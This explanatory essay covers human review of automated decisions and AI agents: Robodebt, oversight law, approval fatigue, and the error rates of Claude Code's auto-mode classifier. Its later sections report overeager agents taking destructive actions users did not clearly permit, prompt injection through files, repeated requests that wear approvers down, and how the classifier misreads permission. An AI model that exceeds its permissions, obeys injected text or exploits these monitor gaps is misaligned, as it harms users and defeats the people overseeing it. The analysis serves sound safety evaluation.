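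*'Just like I thought'* reports that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers can catch errors that conflict with their own view, but they are poorly placed to catch errors they share, and they may reject a correct recommendation when their own judgement is wrong.

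The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop discrimination by AI systems. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either kind of system. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference summary that participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases.

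Staff rejected recommendations no more often when the system was discriminatory, so an institution could mistake their 45% rejection rate for careful checking. Reviewers miss discrimination partly because it is hard to see in a single decision. A bank can have a good reason to refuse one woman a loan, and the unfairness may appear only when someone compares hundreds of refusals, which a reviewer handling one case at a time doesn't do.

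The strongest evidence against Green's view of reviewers comes from Allegheny County. For a time, the software there miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, so staff saw wrong scores for real calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff neither ignored the tool nor followed it automatically, and that their freedom to override it reduced the effect of the wrong scores. Green cites this research and accepts that staff overrode many of the errors.

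These call workers could still read the correct family history in the county's data system, an advantage that most reviewers lack. If the records had contained the mistake too, the workers would have been much less likely to notice it.

### How far Green's argument holds

The Allegheny results show that Green's claim about human ability doesn't always hold, although it remains a sensible starting assumption. Reviewers can correct a system when they have reliable evidence that the system left out or misused. When they have the same evidence as the system but less skill, as with many statistical predictions, their overrides will often do harm.

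Much of Green's evidence also concerns average accuracy, and a safeguard can be worth having even if it lowers that slightly. Suppose a reviewer makes a few routine decisions worse each month but once a year stops an absurd one that would ruin somebody. An experiment with a few dozen ordinary cases would record the harm and probably miss the benefit. An agency could keep most of the benefit by allowing overrides only where the reviewer can point to a fact the system didn't have.

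His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible, but it rests on examples. Testing it would require knowing what the agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have abandoned their algorithms, and others might have run them without human review.

Green considers it an open empirical question how effective human oversight can become. He finds some designs promising, including those that ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's advice. The mismatch of skills he describes applies less to an approver such as Maya when she only has to say what she wanted.

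### How much human review Robodebt had

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people, most of whom owed nothing. It raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The total cost reached 2.4 billion Australian dollars after a further settlement in 2025.

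The scheme's central fault was averaging income. The law based a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight, but the scheme took an annual or other long-period figure from the tax office and divided it evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half would have an annual income of $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having earned $500 in every fortnight of unemployment, and could calculate that they had been overpaid.

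How much people checked these calculations changed over time. The table draws on the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

| Period | What staff did |
|---|---|
| Before Robodebt | Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay information |
| Pilot and manual version, 2015 | Staff handled the cases, but the tax office figure could establish a debt if the recipient didn't respond |
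| Online system, from 2016 | Software calculated the debts and sent the notices, and managers told compliance officers to direct recipients online |
| Later versions, to 2019 | The department redesigned its online and manual processes and hired many staff to deal with enquiries, but went on using averages |

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that, in the first online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. The department had planned this because the predicted savings depended on using fewer staff. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

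The amount of human review in the later versions is harder to establish. In the follow-up investigation *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman was satisfied that the redesigned procedures were fairer and more transparent. However, better procedures for collecting information don't show that an official checked each debt, and the averaging method was still unlawful.

Robodebt's best-known phase is an example of human review being removed rather than of reviewers failing. The Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But restoring a person at the end of the process might have achieved little. Staff in the 2015 manual version followed a rule that accepted the tax office figure when nobody answered, and an official who applied that rule perfectly would still have approved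 a false debt. The earlier compliance officers gave better protection because their job was to find out what a person had earned.

Some reviewers did find the fault. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who could look at a debt afresh, set aside some debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases as directed but kept using averages for everyone else. It could easily ignore the wider point because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

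This history also raises a problem for Green's alternative, because several institutions failed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the department wouldn't change how it assessed income. In 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report against their critics for years. Green's requirement to publish the justification would have helped only if officials had described the method honestly or outsiders could have examined it.

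The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mostly recommended institutional safeguards for automation. It called for a clear route for people to seek review, explanations in plain language, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit automated systems. None of its 57 recommendations would require an official to approve every automated decision.

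### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be in a position to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

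These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, an agent that tidies a user's files won't usually count as high-risk.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, since the students in the flight experiments followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail. The power to reverse an output and the duty to provide support are more useful, because an auditor can check whether an organisation has given its reviewers that power and support.

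Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, it would let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve". Regulators have tried to prevent this. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the UK regulator's view that a rubber stamp doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. These regulators expect reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to weigh all the relevant information.

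In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. This can apply even when the lender's employee makes the final decision, because the court looked at what had determined the outcome.

Regulators also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Like an approval rate, this test can't distinguish careful reviewers from those who decide at random. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have passed it easily. A more informative test would check whether reviewers reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones.

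The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read.

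It also lets organisations automate more decisions. An organisation can generally automate significant decisions that do not use sensitive data, such as health records, if it provides safeguards. It must inform the person affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask.

Review on request costs less than checking every case, but it depends on the affected person recognising the error and proving it. Robodebt shows how this can fail. The department asked people to account for income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some never received the letters because they had moved. Others confirmed an annual figure that was correct, with no warning that the software would average it and charge them a debt.

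### What a reviewer needs

None of these laws can make a review meaningful unless the organisation gives the reviewer time, information, competence and the power to refuse.

Of the things a human reviewer needs, time is the easiest to calculate and the first that an efficiency drive removes. At its peak, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. If a proper review took one hour, that volume would have needed roughly 570 officers spending 35 hours a week on reviews alone. An organisation can't promise such reviews if its expected savings depend on eliminating them. The same calculation is worth making before a company assigns an engineer to approve every action by a large group of agents.

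Reviewers need information other than the system's own output. Allegheny's call workers could compare the score with the family's record, and before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask an employer about pay. A Robodebt reviewer with only the averaged figure would have had nothing to compare it with. Someone reviewing an agent's action likewise needs access to the file, the invoice or the person who made the request. Someone must also examine results across many cases, because faults such as discrimination rarely show up in a single case.

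To be competent, reviewers need to understand the subject and the automated system. A welfare officer will miss the error without knowing both that casual workers' earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight and that the software treats them as constant. London's police officers presumably knew a great deal about identifying suspects, but they didn't know how often their system was wrong. Organisations could correct that by telling reviewers afterwards which matches or decisions were mistaken.

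A reviewer's power to refuse depends partly on the procedure for refusing. Green notes that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and suggests that researchers evaluate such rules. These requirements may discourage careless refusals, but they also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, which a tired reviewer will notice. Asking reviewers to give a short reason for a sample of their approvals too would reduce that imbalance.

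A reviewer also needs a way to act on recurring faults. The tribunal members had time, evidence, legal expertise and full authority over each debt that reached them, but no power over the calculation that produced it. An engineer who refuses the same dangerous command from an agent every morning is in a similar position until somebody changes the agent's permissions.

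## How often to ask, and what repeated prompts do to attention

An engineer who approves every action of a busy agent may see hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. After a while, the engineer stops noticing them. Psychologists call this habituation. A response weakens as the same stimulus repeats, even in someone who isn't tired. Long hours and impatience weaken attention further. This overall decline in attention to an agent's requests is usually called approval fatigue. It overlaps with automation bias, but it grows with the number of prompts, whether or not the person trusts the agent.

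### Habituation to security warnings

Computer users clicked through warnings long before agents existed. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure responses to repeated security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further after that. It dropped much less when the warnings changed their appearance each time. A weaker brain response doesn't prove a worse decision, since people can recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly.

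Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways of drawing people's attention to the most important line in a security dialog. Some were purely visual, and others briefly blocked the risky choice. Their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, measured the effect of repetition. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until a text field inside it changed. With an ordinary dialog, only a third as many people responded to the change after heavy repetition as after light repetition, measured as a share of participants.

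Delaying when people could dismiss the dialog helped, but some of the designs still lost their effect with repetition. The two that kept their effect both forced people to interact with the text that had changed. An approval prompt could use the same approach by making Maya type the folder's name before the "delete" button works. That would be tolerable for a rare deletion but too annoying to require for every file edit. The experiment was artificial and involved no agents.

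People habituate even to around five app-permission warnings a day, and refuse fewer risky apps after three weeks than at the start. A day without warnings restores some of their attention. Habituation also spreads between notices that look alike, so an agent that uses the same style of box for trivial and dangerous questions teaches people to ignore both.

### Number matching for login requests

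A related problem arose when login systems began sending "Was this you?" notifications to people's phones. Kodathala and colleagues note that someone who can trigger these notifications at will may eventually get approval for a login the user never started.

Many providers responded with number matching, which Microsoft made mandatory in its Authenticator app in 2023. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to enter it on their phone. People who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve it by reflex.

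The idea only partly carries over to agents. Maya did start her agent, so the number would be on her screen, and copying it would show that she was present but not that she had read the request. Typing the payment amount or folder name would be a better test, because that information comes from the action itself.

### What people do with an agent's prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier count. When Claude Code instead presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

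The contrast shows that the same people will push back when a question engages them. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before any work has begun, and the user usually has an opinion about it. But users mostly reject plans because they want something done differently, such as writing the tests first, not because they have spotted a danger. The 39% therefore doesn't tell us how many harmful plans people would stop. The 97% is just as hard to interpret, because most of the commands were probably safe.

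Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

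*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts human review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often agents damage files, since people rarely report sessions that went well.

Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that learns from past approvals could make this problem worse. If it treated those clicks as a preference and widened the agent's permissions, a lapse of attention would let the agent take similar actions later without asking.

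### Changes in code review over seven months

Reviewers may also become less strict with agents' work over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents in public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

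In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign of habituation, arguing that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would inspect the code as closely as before. That inference is weak, because improvement in the agents would explain the results almost as well. The agents received updates during the period, better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the study didn't measure the code's quality.

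### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

An experiment with planted commands avoids this problem, because the researchers know which action is dangerous. Anthropic paid a research company to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

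The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937, or 89%, when Anthropic gave it the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people blocked. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

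| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person who answered every prompt, 937 + 6 = 943 commands would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

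The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 6 of those 116, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 it caught, about 15%. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier looked harmless to people too. A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, which these testers rarely did.

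But this calculation applies to people who see every command. The study didn't test people who see only the few actions a classifier is unsure about, with an explanation and time to look. They might catch far more than 5% of the classifier's misses.

Repetition explains only part of the poor result. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and none were risking their own files.

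### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making automatic mode the default. In a comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claims, particularly those about prompt injection.

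The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the human catch rate. Testers with no project to lose may have clicked faster than an engineer would on a production system, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 20 volunteers who saw the plainest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate here. Deciding on requests was their main task, and half the requests were unsafe. Catch rates evidently depend heavily on the situation.

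Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show how people respond after they have caught one. The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. It also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% is based on fewer than 1,053 separate judgements, even though there were 1,053 trials.

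The published results also omit how often people and the classifier refused harmless commands in the study, which matters because an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has different weaknesses. The company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

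Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People might keep manual approval for their most delicate systems, where a mistake does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in automatic mode, the proportion of serious ones would be smaller there even if that mode were no safer.

The study is good evidence that routine prompts can be a very weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap between people and the classifier in ordinary work.

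### When fewer prompts help

Suppose an engineer answers 200 prompts a day and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The second figure is invented for illustration. The engineer then meets 0.2 dangerous actions a day on average. With the study's catch rate of 13.6%, the engineer approves

0.2 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 0.17

of them a day, or about one every six days. A company with 100 such engineers would let through about 17 dangerous actions daily.

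The obvious remedy is to ask less often, so that people read the prompts that remain. Whether this works depends on which prompts disappear. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that still produce a prompt and c the share of those that the person refuses. If every other action simply runs, the number of dangerous actions carried out each day is

0.2 × (1 − s × c).

The table applies this formula to a few cases. The 50% catch rate is a hopeful assumption, not a measurement.

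| Arrangement | Prompts a day | s | c | Dangerous actions carried out a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 200 | 100% | 13.6% | 0.173 |
| Ask rarely, attention as early in a session | 20 | 100% | 17% | 0.166 |
| Ask rarely, much better attention | 20 | 100% | 50% | 0.100 |
| The same, but half the dangerous actions get no prompt | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0.150 |
| The same, but four in five get no prompt | 20 | 20% | 50% | 0.180 |

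Cutting the prompts by 90% barely helps if attention recovers only to the testers' early level. In the last row, the engineer reads prompts far better than before, but dangerous actions run more often because most never reach the engineer. Fewer prompts make the system safer only when s × c rises above the original 13.6%.

The same thing happened in a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, in which each prompt made a simulated approver more likely to accept the next. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the software asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Actions that this last rule let through without a prompt accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points. The ranking of the rules changed when the researchers changed their assumptions about fatigue, so the figures don't show which rule is best.

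Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for a fixed number of reviews and then declines. The test set contained 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews, sending 64% of the actions for review let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed decline and isn't a finding about people. The result also depends on the reviewer starting out perfect. If real reviewers start nearer 17%, saving their attention for the right prompts helps much less, unless the prompts improve.

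### Rules for when to ask

A rule has to pick out the dangerous actions using facts that software can check. Each of the usual candidates misses something.

| Ask when | What the rule catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action | Deletions, payments, sent messages | Scripts whose effects the software can't work out |
| The amount is over a limit | Large payments, mass deletions | Many small actions, unless the limit covers a running total |
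| The recipient is new | Money or data going to a stranger | The wrong file going to a familiar address |
| The agent has written a plan | Misunderstandings of the goal, before work starts | Anything the agent reads or decides later |
| The agent takes any step | Everything, in principle | Whatever an inattentive approver clicks through |

Whether an action can be undone is probably the best first test for when to ask for approval, because a mistaken approval is most serious when nobody can repair the result. Actions the software can't classify, such as running an unfamiliar script, should either prompt the user or run somewhere they can't do harm.

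A limit on single payments should be combined with a limit on the running total. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires a fresh approval after five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, even if the user has already allowed similar actions. In their tests, an attack that stayed under the single-payment limit always succeeded when the gateway didn't track a running total, and never succeeded when it did.

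Approving a plan replaces many small questions with one that people do seem to read. Wang and colleagues found this approach in the coding agent Devin. But a plan can't show Maya an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file the agent hasn't opened yet. The plan also has to list its targets so that software can compare each later deletion with what Maya approved. It makes sense for Maya to approve the plan once and for the agent to ask again only about steps that depart from it, can't be undone or send something out.

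An approval prompt can let people change an action as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers choose between a simple confirmation and handing control to a person, who can change the details before the action runs. If an email has the wrong recipient, for example, the person can correct it rather than approve the flawed email or stop the work.

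No rule will match everybody's idea of risk. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. The roles were prompts to a model rather than real people, but real teams surely differ too. A company should set its own limits and write them down before the agent starts work.

### Letting the model decide when to ask

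Unlike fixed rules, a model can detect that Maya's request was ambiguous. It can also detect that she answered the question two messages ago. These abilities make it tempting to let the agent choose when to ask.

OpenAI's confirmation scores of 0.93 to 1.00 for the GPT-5.6 models suggest that recent models are good at asking for confirmation but not dependable enough to replace enforcement. It is unclear whether needless questions lower the scores. If they don't, a model that asked about everything might score well and still wear its user out.

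Models also differ widely in how often they contact the user. On Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in more than five times as many runs as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so switching models can greatly change the number of questions even if the rules stay the same. The agent's own questions work best as an addition to those rules, for when it is unsure what the user wants. Payments and deletions should wait for approval even if the agent doesn't ask.

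### Limits on repeated requests

An agent that can ask again after every refusal may eventually get approval. If an approver approves one bad request in five, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% after three requests and about 99% after twenty.

A flood limit caps how often an agent can ask for approval. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allows one open request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, accepts at most six calls a minute from a session, and locks the agent out after three refusals. In their simulations, repeated requests led to an approval in every trial without these limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with them. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so the percentages are weak evidence of how real people would respond. The finding that limits reduce approvals is more reliable, because an imperfect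 approver who gets fewer requests has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Asking less about routine actions also helps. In Turan's simulation, it let the reviewer handle roughly twice as many requests before starting to miss dangerous ones.

A lockout also stops legitimate work, and an agent may have a good reason to try again. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is often what the user wants. The software can allow that if it counts the new attempt towards the limit and shows the approver what they refused before. Similarly, Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking the person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

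### Checking whether approvers still read

A company can't tell from its approval rate whether people are still paying attention. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals from one reviewer. In a setting like Claude Code, that would flag too many attentive reviewers. Someone who judges each prompt carefully and approves 97% of them has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22).

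*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors, which measures approvers' attention directly. The software occasionally shows the approver a dangerous request that it will never carry out and records the answer, much as Anthropic's study did. These tests have to be rare and realistic, or people will learn to recognise them. They also reduce goodwill, especially if the company uses the results to punish staff. The paper also recommends matching reviewers' hours to the limits of human attention and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful review. An engineer whose bonus depends on finished tasks has a reason to approve quickly, however good the prompt is.

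### What sandboxes and undo can replace

The most reliable way to reduce prompts is to make more actions harmless. A sandbox does this by running the agent's commands in a closed environment. An agent that can't reach the company's files, network or passwords can run a test suite a hundred times without asking. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability. Wang and colleagues add that approving everything inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration. One shared folder or leftover access token can let the agent reach outside the sandbox, and nobody will see a prompt when it does.

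Willison prefers this kind of limit to relying on a classifier. He wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could do harm if somebody triggered them in the wrong way. Such a limit doesn't depend on a person or a model recognising an attack.

Undo can replace approval where the damage is local and somebody will notice it in time. An agent that edits a draft can save the old version first, and the user can compare the two at the end instead of approving each change. The saved copy has to be somewhere the agent can't access, and it has to last until someone notices the mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. If a prompt said "Maya can restore this folder for 30 days," Maya would know how much care the decision needs.

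Neither a sandbox nor a saved copy helps once an action has effects outside the agent's system. Restoring a backup doesn't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. A sandboxed agent can prepare the payment or the email, but it has to leave the sandbox to send it. If 180 of the engineer's 200 daily prompts concern actions that a sandbox or a saved copy would make harmless, the other 20 are the ones a person should review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

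## Using a second AI model as the approver

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most of the agent's risky actions and decides whether each may run. Its attention doesn't fade over a long session, but like the agent, it has to infer from the user's words what the user has allowed.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose Maya's agent proposes an action. Claude Code handles it in up to three stages.

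1. **Rules.** According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier does. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do edits to files inside the project and actions that a narrow allow rule covers.
2. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first gives a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
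3. **Reasoned check.** If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After repeated refusals, Claude Code goes back to asking Maya, or ends the run if the agent is unattended.

The instructions for Anthropic's classifier include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletions and disabled logging. The classifier must judge what an action does, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It must not treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as an order. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for the project, but a company can add its own servers and storage.

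### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because it might contain a persuasive but false argument, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results because they might contain injected instructions. If a file tells the agent to upload passwords and the agent obeys, the classifier sees only an upload that the user didn't request. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

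Anthropic also found that adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and Maya never named that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of her jobs from one it made up. It also wouldn't receive a listing that showed recent changes in `old-exports`.

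Anthropic has since restored some of this information through software. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's current state. Before the agent publishes code, the classifier receives the destination's public or private status. These facts don't depend on the agent's account, but they help only in situations Anthropic's engineers anticipated.

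### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published three sets of results with its account of the design. The classifier then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What Anthropic measured | Actions tested | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

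The reasoned check removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions. The fast filter had flagged about three fifths of the missed overeager actions before the reasoned check cleared them.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include 10 dangerous ones. The classifier would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless actions. Wrongly blocking an action does little harm while the agent can find another route, but a person who had to check every block would soon expect false alarms.

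The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. This is enough to show that misses are a real problem, but the sample is too small to tell whether the classifier misses one overeager action in ten or one in four, or to detect a modest improvement between versions.

The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they aren't a random sample and exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast filter and compare designs, which may make the classifier look better than it would on new cases.

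### How the classifier misreads permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misread what the user had permitted. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and stops before checking whether the user consented to the action's full effects.

A classifier that approves an agent's actions can misinterpret the user's words in the same way the agent does. If the agent takes "clean up" as permission to overwrite shared history, the classifier can make the same mistake. Removing the agent's prose from the classifier's input wouldn't prevent this, and neither would authenticating the message, because the user did write the misleading words. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

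*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, found further evidence that auto mode gives heavy weight to the user's words. In a scenario about a rent update, auto mode allowed the correct call and blocked two wrong versions when the researchers put their instruction in the system prompt. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. That may be reasonable if the user really wrote the instruction, but it suggests that software could badly weaken the check by mislabelling other text as the user's, as some agents have done with summaries.

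Anthropic has now designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending secrets or private code outside, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add other actions that the classifier should never approve. The classifier still has to identify these actions, but it no longer has to determine whether a vague sentence permits them.

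### Tests that Anthropic arranged

In a two-week test with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic doesn't state who paid for the test. Apollo shared the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier's miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

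That combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%,

so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic knew about. The attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

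Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
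| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zeros are weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, leaving its classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review, OpenAI's automated approver, made a much larger measurable difference, although more attacks succeeded against it than against auto mode.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But if repeated runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 4%.

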